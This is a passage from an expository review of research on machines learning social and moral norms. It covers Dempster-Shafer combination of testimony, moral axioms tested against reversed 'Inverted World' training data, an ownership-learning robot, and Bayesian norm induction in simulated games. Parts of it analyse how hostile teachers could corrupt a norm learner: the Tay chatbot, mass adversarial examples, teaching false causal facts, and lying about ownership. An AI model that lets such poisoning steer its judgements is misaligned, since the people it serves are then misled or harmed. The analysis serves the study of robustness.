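| Deontic status | prohibited |
| Prevalence | (empty) |

"People rarely talk in libraries" would fill the frame's prevalence slot and leave its deontic status slot empty. Because the frame records the two separately, the system can represent cheating as both common and prohibited.

To fill the slots, a parser first turns the sentence into logical statements. These represent an event of talking, somebody who performs it, a place where it happens, the fact that this place is a library, and a negated "should" that governs all of this. Hand-written rules then take the norm's deontic status from the modal verb, its behaviour from the link between an action and whoever performs it, and its context from the link between the event and its place. If the sentence names no place, as in "you should not steal", the system fills the context slot with its most general concept of a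 location.

The parsing needs common-sense knowledge because most words have several meanings. In "you can run in the park", "run" might describe a person running or water flowing from a tap. The parser keeps both readings, and the rules then apply the conversational expectation that "you can" or "you should" will be followed by a human action. NextKB, a large knowledge base of everyday concepts, classifies running, but not the flow of a liquid, as a human action, so the system discards the water reading. The inference is easy to follow, but it works only if someone has entered the relevant concepts in NextKB.

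Modal verbs also need interpretation. Strictly, "you can eat on the bus" means only that eating is not prohibited, so it could still be obligatory. Olson and Forbus reason that a person giving instructions would have said "should" if they had meant it, so they read "can" as "optional". Someone who asks "Can I eat here?", however, is asking only whether eating is prohibited. The system treats a bare command such as "Sit in church" as an obligation. It also converts "ought to", "should" and "must" to "obligatory", so it loses the degrees of demand that Malle and colleagues wanted a machine to represent.

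### Combining what several people say

Several people may make statements about the same behaviour in the same context. The system combines them with Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence named after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. The theory starts from a set $\Theta$ of possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. Here

$$\Theta = \{\text{obligatory},\ \text{optional},\ \text{prohibited}\}.$$

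Dempster-Shafer theory divides a total of 1 among *sets* of these three answers, whereas ordinary probability would divide it among the answers themselves. Each set's share is called its mass, $m$. Mass on {obligatory, optional} supports "permitted" without choosing between the two. Mass on all of $\Theta$ supports no answer over any other, so it represents ignorance. Olson and Forbus give the example of a child on a first visit to a steakhouse who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor while nobody objects. Throwing shells could be optional or even obligatory there, so the evidence should count as mass on {obligatory, optional}.

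Two sums turn masses into an interval for any set of answers $A$:

$$\text{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \text{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B).$$

The lower bound of the interval is the belief in $A$, $\text{Bel}(A)$, which is the total mass that supports $A$ outright. The upper bound is the plausibility of $A$, $\text{Pl}(A)$, which is the total mass compatible with $A$.

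Dempster's rule combines two sources with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$. For every non-empty set $C$,

$$m_{12}(C) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{A \cap B = C} m_1(A)\,m_2(B), \qquad K = \sum_{A \cap B = \emptyset} m_1(A)\,m_2(B).$$

The rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the answers the two sets share. If the sets share none, the sources contradict each other, and the product goes into $K$. Finally, the rule discards $K$ and scales up the remaining masses so that they add to 1.

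Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana and Ben both tell a machine that talking in the library is prohibited. The machine gives Ana's statement a mass of 0.6 and Ben's 0.7, and assigns the remaining 0.4 and 0.3 to ignorance. The statements don't contradict each other, so $K = 0$. The combined mass on ignorance is the product $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$, and "prohibited" gets the other 0.88. Carla then says that talking is permitted, and the machine gives her statement a mass of 0.5.

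| | Carla: permitted (0.5) | Carla: ignorance (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana and Ben: prohibited (0.88)** | contradiction, 0.44 | prohibited, 0.44 |
| **Ana and Ben: ignorance (0.12)** | permitted, 0.06 | ignorance, 0.06 |

Here $K = 0.44$, so the machine divides the other three products by 0.56. "Prohibited" falls to about 0.79, and "permitted" and ignorance get about 0.11 each. The interval for "prohibited" was [0.88, 1] before Carla spoke and is now roughly [0.79, 0.89]. The upper number fell because Carla's statement is evidence against the prohibition, whereas Ana's and Ben's statements had left only some ignorance.

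The theory uses intervals to separate ignorance from conflict. A machine that has heard nothing about talking in libraries has the interval [0, 1], while one that has heard two opposite statements, each with a mass of 0.9, has about [0.47, 0.53]. A single probability might be 0.5 in both cases, which would not show whether the machine should ask somebody or has already found that people disagree. The theory also requires no prior probabilities, which appealed to Olson and Forbus because it is hard to say where priors for a norm would come from.

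The rule also has weaknesses. It treats its sources as independent, so if Ben merely repeated what Ana told him, the machine would still count his statement as new evidence. It also discards contradictions, however large. In Olson and Forbus's example, a bus driver and a sign permit the machine to eat on the bus, two friends tell it not to, and a stranger tells it that it should. With 0.9 assigned to each statement, "optional" and "prohibited" end up with about 0.48 each and "obligatory" with 0.04. More than 99% of the multiplied mass goes into contradictions, yet the final intervals are less than 0.01 wide. Partly for this reason, Sarathy and colleagues had instead used a weighted average of the old interval and the new evidence, which gives accumulated evidence some inertia.

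Olson and Forbus also give every statement the same 0.9, whoever makes it, so the bus driver's statement has no more weight than the stranger's. The system believes a norm when the midpoint of its interval reaches 0.9. A single statement is enough, since the midpoint of [0.9, 1] is 0.95. In the illustration, the machine would have believed the prohibition after Ana and Ben spoke, when the midpoint was 0.94, and stopped believing it after Carla spoke, when the midpoint fell to 0.84.

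### Tests on etiquette and encyclopedia sentences

For the 2021 tests, Olson and Forbus assembled 100 sentences that state a norm, writing some themselves and simplifying others from etiquette books and websites. Half were instructions, such as "You should not eat in the bathroom", and half described what people do, such as "People often sing at recitals". They added 135 sentences that state no norm. Some came from simplified Wikipedia articles on subjects such as mathematics and Immanuel Kant. Others were designed to look like norms, such as "Karli yelled in the library", which includes a behaviour and a context but no judgement of the behaviour.

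The rules built a frame for all 100 norm sentences and correctly ignored 131 of the other 135, a precision of 0.96. Olson and Forbus then asked the trained system 94 questions, half about deontic status and half about prevalence, such as "How often is someone crying at a funeral?" It answered all of them correctly.

These results show that the parts of the system work together, but little else. The questions were about sentences the system had just read, and it interpreted both with the same rules. Olson and Forbus did not compare the system with any other. Where two training sentences disagreed, as with "you should eat in the kitchen" and "you can eat in the kitchen", they asked only whether eating there was permitted, which both sentences support. So the test never required the system to resolve the kind of conflict that Dempster-Shafer theory is meant to handle. Olson and Forbus say their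 largest problem is covering a broader range of language, and current language models would probably solve much of it.

### Right only by luck

The 2021 system would have learned "you should steal" as readily as "you should not steal". In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) counts this as a fault of every purely empirical learner, including his own system and Delphi, a neural model that learned to judge everyday conduct from people's judgements. He warns of the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and took down the same day. Within 15 hours, Tay had both called feminism a "cult" and said it loved feminism, depending on what users had told it.

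Olson argues that everything such a learner believes about right and wrong depends on its training data. If one of its moral beliefs is true, this is only because the data happened to be right, and with the opposite data it would have believed the opposite. Philosophers call this epistemic luck, and Olson concludes that the learner's true moral beliefs are not knowledge because they are true by luck.

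The argument applies to moral norms but not to conventions. Only a community's practice makes it correct to wear a suit to a meeting, so a learner that copies the practice is not right merely by luck. Olson takes the distinction from research on moral development, in which people said that hitting someone would still be wrong if an authority allowed it, but were more willing to let an authority change a rule about clothes. He turns this into a test for machines, which is to train the learner on reversed data and check that its verdicts about conventions change but its moral verdicts do not.

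The argument is correct that such a learner depends on its data, but one or two bad teachers do not necessarily corrupt it. Under Dempster's rule, combining three statements that stealing is prohibited with one that it is permitted, each with a mass of 0.9, gives "prohibited" a mass of 0.99. The danger is bad teachers who outnumber the good ones or never stop. Olson considers the reply that a model could be trained on carefully chosen moral data before it learns from the public. He rejects it because later data could override that training, and it is far easier to expose a machine to millions of hostile examples than to do the same to a person.

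### How the axioms enter the inference

In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) gave the learner five principles from the start. Four prohibit harming an agent, restricting someone's freedom, treating people unfairly and hindering their access to resources. The fifth is an obligation to help others. Each is a frame like any other, except that it needs no evidence and usually applies in every context.

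A principle against harm is useless until the machine can tell what counts as harm, so the system connects particular acts to the axioms by inference. Write $F(y \mid b)$ for "$y$ is prohibited in context $b$". The rule for prohibitions is

$$F(y \mid b),\quad x \Rightarrow y,\quad c \Rightarrow b \qquad\text{together give}\qquad F(x \mid c).$$

If harming an agent is prohibited, and kicking a dog is a way of harming an agent, then kicking a dog is prohibited. The system establishes the second premise by setting up an imaginary situation in which somebody kicks a dog and trying to prove from NextKB that somebody in it is harming an agent. It finds that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a kind of harm. But in the published example, the logical description of the kick already labels the dog as the "object harmed", so whoever translates the sentence into logic makes part of the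 moral judgment.

Olson and Forbus call a verdict that follows from an axiom *knowledge* and a verdict that rests on testimony *belief*. When the machine has to take a position, it uses knowledge if it has any on the matter and belief otherwise. Dempster's rule does not combine the axioms with the testimony, so no amount of testimony that kicking dogs is good can override them. In the 2022 paper, Olson suggests that such testimony can still serve as evidence of what the population thinks. A machine could then predict that its neighbours approve of something it rejects.

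Linking norms to axioms gives the machine a stated reason for a norm, something missing from the four steps of Arnold and Scheutz. If someone asks the machine why it should not kick the dog, it can answer that kicking harms an agent. But it has such reasons only for moral norms. It would know that people demand silence in the library but not why, so it could not work out why an ambulance crew may speak there.

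Deriving norms by implication can also produce absurd results. For example, Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. Helping a robbed man requires that there was a robbery, so a careless rule would imply that somebody ought to have robbed Smith. Olson and Forbus avoid this by recording the robbery in the context slot, which makes it a condition of the duty rather than part of what Jones has to bring about.

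The system can also derive contradictory norms. For example, a surgeon who has to cure a patient must cut them, which causes harm, so the system can derive that the harm is both obligatory and prohibited. Olson and Forbus welcome the contradiction because it flags a moral dilemma, which a further procedure might settle by comparing degrees of harm. The 2023 system has no such procedure, and would need one before it could be useful in surgery.

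### Teachers who reverse every norm

To test the axioms, Olson and Forbus collected 133 descriptions of bad behaviour from studies of moral development and reversed the verdict on each. In this "Inverted World", everyone teaches that people ought to hit each other, talk back to teachers and eat with their fingers. They trained one learner with the axioms and one without, then asked both about the 109 distinct items, 34 of them moral and 75 conventional.

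| Correct verdicts | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral items | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| – resting on a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| – resting on the duty to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventional items | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

For a conventional item, the correct verdict is the one the Inverted World teaches. The learner with axioms accepted the strange table manners but rejected hitting. Its one mistake on a convention was to reject talking back to a teacher, because NextKB linked talking back to harm. In two of the 28 correct moral verdicts, it gave a different reason from the expected one. For example, it rejected coercing someone with a gun because of the harm rather than the lost freedom, which is a minor error.

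The failures with the duty to help follow from the logic. Prohibitions pass from general acts to specific ones, so a ban on harm covers kicking and stabbing. Obligations pass from specific acts to general ones, so a duty to share implies a duty to help, since sharing is a way of helping, but a duty to help does not imply a duty to share in particular. So when the teachers said that one should not help an injured person, the axiom could not block that norm. Olson and Forbus suggest adding more specific duties, such as donating once a year, or having the machine work out what would happen to the other person if it did nothing.

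The comparison with the other learner is less informative than 28 against 0 suggests, because a learner that believes whatever its teachers tell it will fail every question when the teachers are always wrong. The experiment measures how many of the 34 moral items NextKB could connect to an axiom, and the researchers helped by adding missing concepts to NextKB by hand. Where the original studies disagreed about whether an item was moral or conventional, the researchers also chose the label that agreed with their principles. The result for conventions is more impressive, because broad principles could easily have blocked many harmless customs, and they blocked only one.

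The teachers in this experiment lied only about norms. The system's knowledge of what causes harm also comes from the outside world, and Olson and Forbus want it to grow with experience, so teachers could lie about that too. Someone could get around the axiom without disputing it by teaching the system that kicking doesn't hurt dogs.

### Who chooses the axioms

A programmer has to write down the five principles, and the machine accepts them because the programmer did. On this view, the axioms are more testimony, which the public can't override. The machine depends on luck as much as before, but in who programs it rather than in what the public tells it. Olson raises this objection himself and compares it to the objection against divine command theory, the view that acts are right because God commands them.

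He answers that the principles should be abstract enough to depend much less on any one society than ordinary norms do. He says he takes the objection seriously, and that researchers should work out what a more autonomous moral reasoner would need before rushing to build one.

His answer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Among the possible sources of principles, he lists moral foundations theory, whose foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty were derived from the beliefs of many cultures. The 2023 axioms resemble care, fairness and liberty, but none corresponds to loyalty, authority or sanctity. This omission matters in a case Olson and Forbus discuss, that of Brahmans who hold that eating chicken after a funeral harms a soul in the afterlife. Olson and Forbus want their system to deny that this is a moral prohibition, though it may accept it as a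 convention. They openly defend this as a belief in universal moral truths, but many people whose norms the machine would have to learn do not share that belief. A more modest defence is that five written principles are easier to read and dispute than the thousands of judgements in a training set.

### From a community's norms to one person's wishes

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) add a slot to the 2021 frames for the person who holds the norm, so that each norm is represented as someone's attitude, as in "Leo believes cooking in the morning is impermissible". In his doctoral thesis, *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) builds separate theories for what one person believes and what a population believes.

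Combining one person's statements requires a separate theory because people change their minds. For example, Karli said "Do not help me cook" a few weeks ago but now says "Help me cook these vegetables". Dempster's rule ignores the order of the statements, so it would treat them as conflicting reports from two witnesses. Earlier programs usually resolved such conflicts by favouring the most recent, most specific or most authoritative norm, and many did so by rewriting the stored norms. After a long series of changes, this takes a lot of computation and is hard to follow. Olson instead uses defeasible rules to derive norms from a person's statements. For instance, a norm against yelling in a library also covers yelling loudly, but such a conclusion can be withdrawn if it conflicts with something else the person has said. He formally proves that the rules resolve conflicts, including those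 where one behaviour is a special case of the other or the two only overlap.

For populations, the thesis keeps belief functions but modifies Dempster's rule, and proves that the result satisfies six axioms that Olson thinks any method of norm learning should meet. These axioms govern how to combine evidence and are separate from the moral axioms. The new theory also accounts for each speaker's reliability, which the fixed 0.9 could not do. A third part of the thesis formally proves that grounding a learner in moral principles makes it more robust.

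Olson implemented the theories in Companion, the software architecture behind the earlier systems, and evaluated them in three experiments. The first tested learning norms from sentences, another repeated the Inverted World test, and the third used SocialBot, an assistant that learns people's privacy norms in conversation and follows them as they change. SocialBot's task is closer to a real assistant's work than answering questions about funerals and elevators. For example, when Jan asks what Karli likes, SocialBot refuses to answer because Karli believes it should not share this.

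A household robot would need both theories, because the people whose statements it pools also change their minds. Olson agrees that the two should be combined but says he does not yet know how.

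## Inferring rules from corrections and from other people's behaviour

People rarely explain their norms to newcomers, who instead learn them by being interrupted ("Don't, that's Casey's!") or by watching others. The computer scientist Zhi-Xuan Tan has co-developed a system for each case. One is a robot that learns from interruptions which objects it may handle. The other is a simulated agent that gets no corrections and infers its neighbours' norms from what they do and what they could do but don't.

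### A robot that learns whose things are whose

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, imagine a house-cleaning robot that picks up a mug to take it to the sink and is told not to because the mug belongs to Casey. From this one correction, the robot learns who owns the mug, that it must not pick the mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. It stores each kind of information separately.

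- A rule forbids an action under stated conditions, such as "forbid throwing away if owned by anyone". The robot treats whatever no rule forbids as allowed.
- A permission allows or forbids one action on one object. It can record an exception, for instance that the robot may handle everything of Blake's except a favourite pencil.
- An ownership table gives the probability that a particular person owns a particular object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because people sometimes own things jointly.

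Uncertainty in the table carries over to the rules. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, and knows of no other possible owner, then it is 75% sure that the rule about owned things applies to the wallet. The robot leaves the wallet alone if this probability is above a threshold chosen by its user, and otherwise puts the wallet in the bin.

The robot learns rules by rule induction, searching for general conditions that fit particular cases. Suppose somebody stops it from throwing away Casey's mug. The robot starts from the broadest possible rule, "never throw anything away", and tries adding conditions such as "if it is owned", "if it is red" or "if it is in this area". It looks for a version that still covers the mug but covers as few as possible of the objects the robot is allowed to throw away. If the best version is good enough, the robot adds it to its rulebook. When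 a person allows something that a rule forbids, the robot finds a narrower version of the rule that covers the allowed object and few forbidden ones, then removes the cases that version covers from the original rule. Because people would find it hard to live with a robot that rewrote all its rules after every remark, it changes the rulebook one example at a time.

People can also state a rule outright, but they leave out conditions. "Don't touch my stuff!" often means "don't touch my stuff while I'm using it". So if earlier examples contradict a stated rule, the program adds conditions before accepting it. It never makes a stated rule broader, because a speaker who meant everybody's stuff would have said so. Olson and Forbus made the same kind of assumption about how people talk when they read "can" as "optional".

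### Working out who owns what

All of this depends on who owns each object, and people will not label every one. A statistical classifier predicts an object's owner from its position, its colour and how recently each person handled it. The classifier learns from objects people have already claimed, and assumes that objects close together or used at similar times tend to have the same owner. It is the learned part of the system in the narrow sense, and the rules and probabilities form the reasoner.

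The robot can also work backwards from a correction. If it knows that it must not throw away owned things, and someone stops it from throwing away a cup, the cup probably has an owner. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$P(\text{owned}\mid\text{forbidden}) = \frac{P(\text{forbidden}\mid\text{owned})\;P(\text{owned})}{P(\text{forbidden})}$$

Suppose the robot initially gave the cup a 0.3 probability of having an owner (the numbers are invented). If its only rule on throwing things away is the one about owned things, then $P(\text{forbidden})$ is also 0.3, $P(\text{forbidden}\mid\text{owned})$ is 1, and the correction raises the probability of an owner to 1. Now suppose the robot also has a rule against throwing away red things, and the cup is clearly red. Then $P(\text{forbidden})$ was already 1, and the probability of an owner stays at 0.3, because the colour is enough to explain the correction.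 The jump to certainty in the first case seems rash, because the formula treats the robot's rules as complete and leaves no room for a reason outside them.

When a person unexpectedly forbids an action, the robot may be wrong about the rule or about who owns the object. The researchers wanted to weigh both possibilities together but had no principled way to say how probable each rule was beforehand, so they used a cut-off. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with what the rules predict, the robot looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its estimate of who owns the object.

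The system also restricts what its parts can pass to one another. The classifier's guess about whether a person owns an object serves as the prior in Bayes' rule, unless that person has explicitly claimed the object, in which case the claim replaces the guess. The robot uses the result of the inference to answer questions about ownership, but never to train the classifier or induce rules. Otherwise, it would learn from its own conclusions and grow more confident without new evidence.

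### Tests with blocks and with a physical robot

In simulation, 20 coloured blocks lay on a table. Three agents owned five each and five had no owner. The true rules forbade throwing away any owned block, picking up the second agent's blocks and collecting red ones. Tan and colleagues gave the program permissions for some of the blocks and checked how well its induced rules predicted what was allowed, averaging over 100 trials. (Their text gives the middle condition as 75% of the blocks, but their results table says half.)

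| Correct predictions | All permissions given | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership known | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Ownership uncertain | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

A program that assumed everything was allowed would score 58.3%, so the rule learner does well with enough examples and still beats that baseline with five. But when examples were few or ownership was uncertain, the induced rules often meant something quite different from the true ones, even though they predicted most permissions. The percentages understate this problem, because a rule that happens to fit these 20 blocks may fail on the next 20. The researchers reply that a person who notices a wrong rule can simply state the right one, which is an advantage of rules that people can read.

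The published figures show that the parts can run together without harm, but the evidence that they help one another is weaker. Without the backward inference, the program identified the owners of unclaimed blocks with 90.4% accuracy. With it, accuracy was 89.7% when the program learned the rules itself and 89.6% when it had them from the start. The researchers also gave the program the true owners of the training blocks, so the backward inference had little to add. They say the inference recovered the right owners in a test without that information, but they publish no figures for it.

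In a fuller test, the program had to clear the table while learning the same rules, and it received a correction after each mistake. When told to throw everything away, it made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a program that knew no norms. When told to collect everything, it also averaged 6.3 mistakes, but the program that knew no norms averaged only 8.75, so the gain was much smaller.

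The researchers then filmed a two-armed Baxter robot in three scenes. In the first, Xuan tells the robot to clear the workspace and stops it with "No Baxter, that's mine!" when it reaches for a red object. The robot leaves that object and the other red ones, which it correctly guesses are Xuan's too. Then a second researcher, Jake, orders it to throw away one of Xuan's objects, and it refuses with an apology. Jake claims the object as his alone and repeats the order, and the robot throws it away. In the last scene, people forbid the robot to touch three owned blocks and allow it to touch an unowned one, and it learns not to pick up owned blocks.

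Jake succeeds by design, because an explicit claim counts for more than a guess and a claim of sole ownership cancels the earlier one. The same design lets anyone willing to lie have a colleague's things thrown out. The robot can't represent borrowing and has no method for handling conflicting norms, and its rules govern only its own actions. It also can't learn a norm from how people treat each other's belongings, though the researchers list this ability as one of the next steps.

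### Behaviour that desires do not explain

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, take that step in simulation. Their learner assumes that everyone around it pursues their own desires but may also follow one shared set of norms, whose content it doesn't know. When it sees people repeatedly give up something they would want, or put effort into something that brings them nothing, it calculates that a shared norm has become the more likely explanation. Malle and colleagues reasoned the same way about people who wait at an ice-cream stand.

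Assuming that norms are shared lets the learner pool observations of different people, because each person's behaviour is evidence about the same rules. The learner also treats everyone as if they knew the norms for certain, so it doesn't have to work out what each neighbour thinks the norms are, which would be much harder.

The setting is a Markov game, in which several agents act in a shared world that changes from state to state and each collects its own reward. A norm $\nu$ is a test on an agent's history $h$, with $\nu(h) = 1$ if the agent has violated the norm and 0 if it has complied. Each agent $i$ maximises its ordinary reward minus the expected cost of violations:

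$$R'_i = R_i - \sum_{\nu} P_i(\nu)\, C_i(\nu)\, \nu(h)$$

Here $P_i(\nu)$ is the agent's belief that the norm holds and $C_i(\nu)$ is the penalty the agent attaches to breaking it. In the experiments, an apple adds 1 to the agent's reward, an action subtracts 0.01, and breaking a prohibition subtracts 1. An agent that is certain an apple is off limits therefore makes a small net loss by taking it.

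The apples grow in a small world built from DeepMind's Melting Pot simulator. They grow back faster when other apples surround them and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Coloured areas mark each agent's territory, and each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". One prohibition forbids stepping onto a square with an apple in someone else's territory. Each obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once dirt covers more than 30% of the river, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Another obligation requires farmers to compensate cleaners with apples.

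Agents plan ahead instead of following trained habits. Normally an agent looks for the actions that bring the most reward without breaking a prohibition. When an obligation is triggered, the agent pursues it until it is met and queues any others. For each candidate norm, the learner uses the same planner to predict what a neighbour would do if the norm held, then compares the prediction with what the neighbour did.

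### The update and its shortcuts

For one candidate norm and one observed action $a$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\nu\mid a) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s,\nu)\,P(\nu)}{\pi(a\mid s,\nu)\,P(\nu) + \pi(a\mid s,\text{no norm})\,\big(1-P(\nu)\big)}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s,\nu)\propto e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a)}.$$

$\pi(a\mid s,\nu)$ is the probability of the action if the norm holds. It depends on $Q^{\nu}(s,a)$, the long-run value the planner assigns the action under that norm. The exponential makes better actions more likely without making worse ones impossible, so a neighbour's occasional mistake doesn't ruin the inference. An action worth one apple more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

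The learner considers 68 candidate norms, which can combine into about $3 \times 10^{20}$ different sets. It can't check them all, so it uses a mean-field approximation, updating the probability of each norm separately as if that norm were the only one in force. To act while still unsure, it can follow every norm whose probability has reached 0.95, or it can draw a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, follow it for a while and draw again. The random method makes agents try out norms they are still unsure about.

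A lawn illustrates how the update behaves (the numbers are invented). A newcomer sees people walk around a lawn although the path across it is shorter, and starts with a probability of 0.1 that walking on the grass is prohibited. If there is a prohibition, 95% of people go around. If there isn't, half do. Each person who goes around multiplies the odds of a norm by $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after five people they are

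$$\tfrac{1}{9} \times 1.9^5 \approx 2.75,$$

a probability of about 0.73. Then somebody cuts across. The model expects this of 5% of people if the norm holds and of 50% if it doesn't, so the odds fall to a tenth of what they were and the probability drops to about 0.22. It takes four more people going around to undo the effect of that one. From the start, without any violation, the newcomer would need to see nine people go around to pass the 0.95 threshold.

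The 50% figure depends on what people want. Suppose the grass is wet and 90% of people would go around it even without a norm. Then five avoidances should raise the probability only from 0.1 to about 0.13. A newcomer who doesn't know the grass is wet will still calculate 0.73, and will be close to believing in a norm that doesn't exist.

### What the learner got right and wrong

In the main learning experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It started with a belief of 0.05 in each of 68 candidate norms and was counted as having learned a norm once its belief in that norm reached 0.95. It learned most of the five norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan contrast this with earlier learners that adjusted their habits in response to rewards and needed millions of steps, though those learners had no ready-made list of norms and no built-in planner.

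The following table gives averages over 13 runs. Recall is the share of the practised norms that the newcomer had learned, and precision is the share of the newcomer's learned norms that the others practised.

| Part of the 300 steps elapsed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Precision | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

By the end, the newcomer had found about four of the five norms but believed there were roughly thirteen. With only one practised norm, precision fell to 0.06. More observation made this worse because the newcomer kept adding false norms after it had learned most of the true ones.

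Some of the false norms are nearly the same as true ones and do little damage. A cleaner who starts work when the river is 30% dirty also satisfies a rule to start at 40%, so the newcomer ends up believing both. A learner that compared whole sets of norms could detect that the 30% rule already accounts for the behaviour, but the mean-field approximation prevents that comparison.

Other false norms arise because some conditions rarely occur. The newcomer learned that nobody may move while more than 55% of the river is dirty. The cleaners kept the river below that level, so the newcomer hardly ever saw anyone move in those conditions. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The belief is harmless as long as the cleaners do their job. If they stopped, the newcomer would stand still when the river needed cleaning.

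The newcomer made the opposite error with the farmers' duty to pay. A farmer has to run after a cleaner to hand over the apples and often fails to catch one. The newcomer took the missed payments as evidence against the norm, and its average confidence reached only 0.4. People would distinguish a farmer who tries and fails from one who doesn't bother, but the model can't because it has no representation of trying.

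The simulated community collected more reward, and fewer of its apple fields dried up, when the experienced agents followed all five norms than when they followed none. The duty to clean the river seems to account for much of this improvement. The rules against picking apples in sparse areas had little effect, probably because agents also lose reward by leaving apples uneaten.

### Passing norms on

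A community keeps its norms only if newcomers learn them before the experienced members leave. Oldenburg and Tan tested this with six agents, two in each role. Three of the six knew the norms at the start. The agents died at staggered times, and each time a novice with a belief of 0.05 in every norm took the dead agent's place.

The ban on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Everyone is subject to it, so a novice has five others to learn from. Obligations were lost much more easily. A novice cleaner can learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner, and sees them performed only occasionally. Even when agents lived for 600 steps, twice as long as the newcomer in the earlier experiment took to learn most norms, the group did not reliably pass on its obligations and eventually forgot them all.

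The researchers had not expected this, and suspect that the random method of choosing norms caused it. These agents drew a new set of norms every 10 steps. If a cleaner on its way to the river drew a set without the duty to clean, it went back to picking apples, and the novice watching it had one fewer example of cleaning. If this is the cause, the failure comes from how the agents handle doubt, and wouldn't necessarily arise in a group that commits to a goal once it has started.

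In the last experiment, three learners started with no norms and still came to agree on some. They did so because an agent trying out a norm looks to the others like one that already knows it. The others then become more confident in the norm and comply more often, which provides further evidence for it. Some of these norms were useful, such as a duty for egalitarians to clean the river. Others were pointless, and one of the most common was a ban on moving while facing east. The appendix lists it at "0.46%", presumably meaning a share of 0.46, or six of the 13 runs.

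Oldenburg and Tan note that human societies have pointless norms too, and that these may help keep a system of norms stable. They attribute the pointless norms in their experiment to the built-in penalty for violating a norm, which discourages agents from dropping it. The learners' assumption that everyone else already knows the norms must also contribute, since it leads each learner to treat the others' guesses as knowledge. This mistake is close to the pluralistic ignorance that Coggins and Steinert describe.

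### How much behaviour can reveal

Arnold and Scheutz argued that the same record of behaviour fits several deontic statuses. Oldenburg and Tan's learner can often resolve this ambiguity by also estimating what people want. If people never take the apples next door, they may be forbidden to, or they may not want them. A learner that estimates how much they like apples can infer which is more likely. Similarly, a cleaner who gives up picking apples to clean the river probably has a duty to clean it.

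The method can't detect a norm against something nobody wants to do, because people are equally likely to avoid it with or without the norm, so seeing them avoid it doesn't change the learner's belief. It also fails for norms that many people break. The model defines a norm as a rule that agents comply with nearly all the time, so every violation is evidence that the norm doesn't exist. A learner watching drivers speed on a motorway would soon conclude that the speed limit isn't in force. The learner observes prevalence, and infers demand from people complying when they would rather do otherwise. Seeing people disapprove of speeding would correct the error, but the experiments leave out sanctions such as disapproval. Oldenburg and Tan say the framework could include them as evidence.

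Three conditions in the simulation made the inference much easier than it would be in a real town. All five norms were on the learner's list of 68 candidates, and it can never learn a norm that isn't on the list. The learner knew what its neighbours wanted, because they all valued apples and effort in the same way. It could also see everything everyone did, in a world small enough to plan through. The wet lawn shows what happens without the second condition. Habits, superstitions and physical limitations also affect what people do, and a learner that considers only desires and norms will mistake their effects for norms.

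The earlier ownership robot had to work out who owned what while learning the rules, whereas Oldenburg and Tan's later system doesn't have to infer whose territory it is looking at. A household robot would need to do what both systems do.

### Letting a language model propose the rules

The fixed list of candidates is the easiest of these conditions to relax. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could supply the prior, since its training data includes a great deal about which norms communities tend to have. The model might give a reasonable starting probability to a cleaning duty and almost none to a ban on moving while facing east. It could also translate written rules into the formal notation the planner needs.

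*Language and Experience* (2025) describes a learner that works along these lines, although it learns the rules of simple video games, not social norms. Even a game with five objects allows more than $10^{20}$ possible rulebooks. The learner holds 20 candidates at a time, repeatedly makes small changes to them, and favours those that best fit its experience and the advice it has received. A language model influences which changes the learner tries. If another player sends the message "yellow kills you", the learner asks the language model multiple-choice questions about particular rules. The answers make the learner more likely to propose a rule that yellow objects are deadly, so it converges faster.

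This division of labour would suit norms, because the language model contributes general knowledge while the probabilities reflect the evidence. It would also add a learned component to Oldenburg and Tan's design, which otherwise relies almost entirely on a reasoner. But the candidate rules would still have to fit a formal language that somebody had designed, and a rule about yellow objects is easier to write in one than "show her some respect". *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) recommends norm-augmented Markov games as a route to normative competence, and lists translating written norms into structured form among the open questions. It describes the wider family of approaches as "still mostly theoretical". Tan is one of the paper's main contributors, so its recommendation isn't independent support.

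A language model without the probabilistic part does not seem to be a substitute. Li and colleagues found that language models could sometimes learn from sanctions on their own violations but made little use of other agents' behaviour. Wynn and colleagues had language models state a community's norm after reading its members' messages. In one case, the norm was to include a certain symbol, and the members also had a few quirks, such as using the made-up word "velmish". The model's statement of the norm listed both the symbol and the quirks as requirements.

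Oldenburg and Tan's learner would probably make the same mistake. Nobody has an obvious reason to write "velmish", so its regular use is the kind of behaviour that desires do not explain. The real norm differs in that members refuse to answer a newcomer who leaves out the symbol, and a learner has to take account of such refusals to notice the difference.

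## Judging exceptions by combining a language model with an explicit model of a rule's purpose

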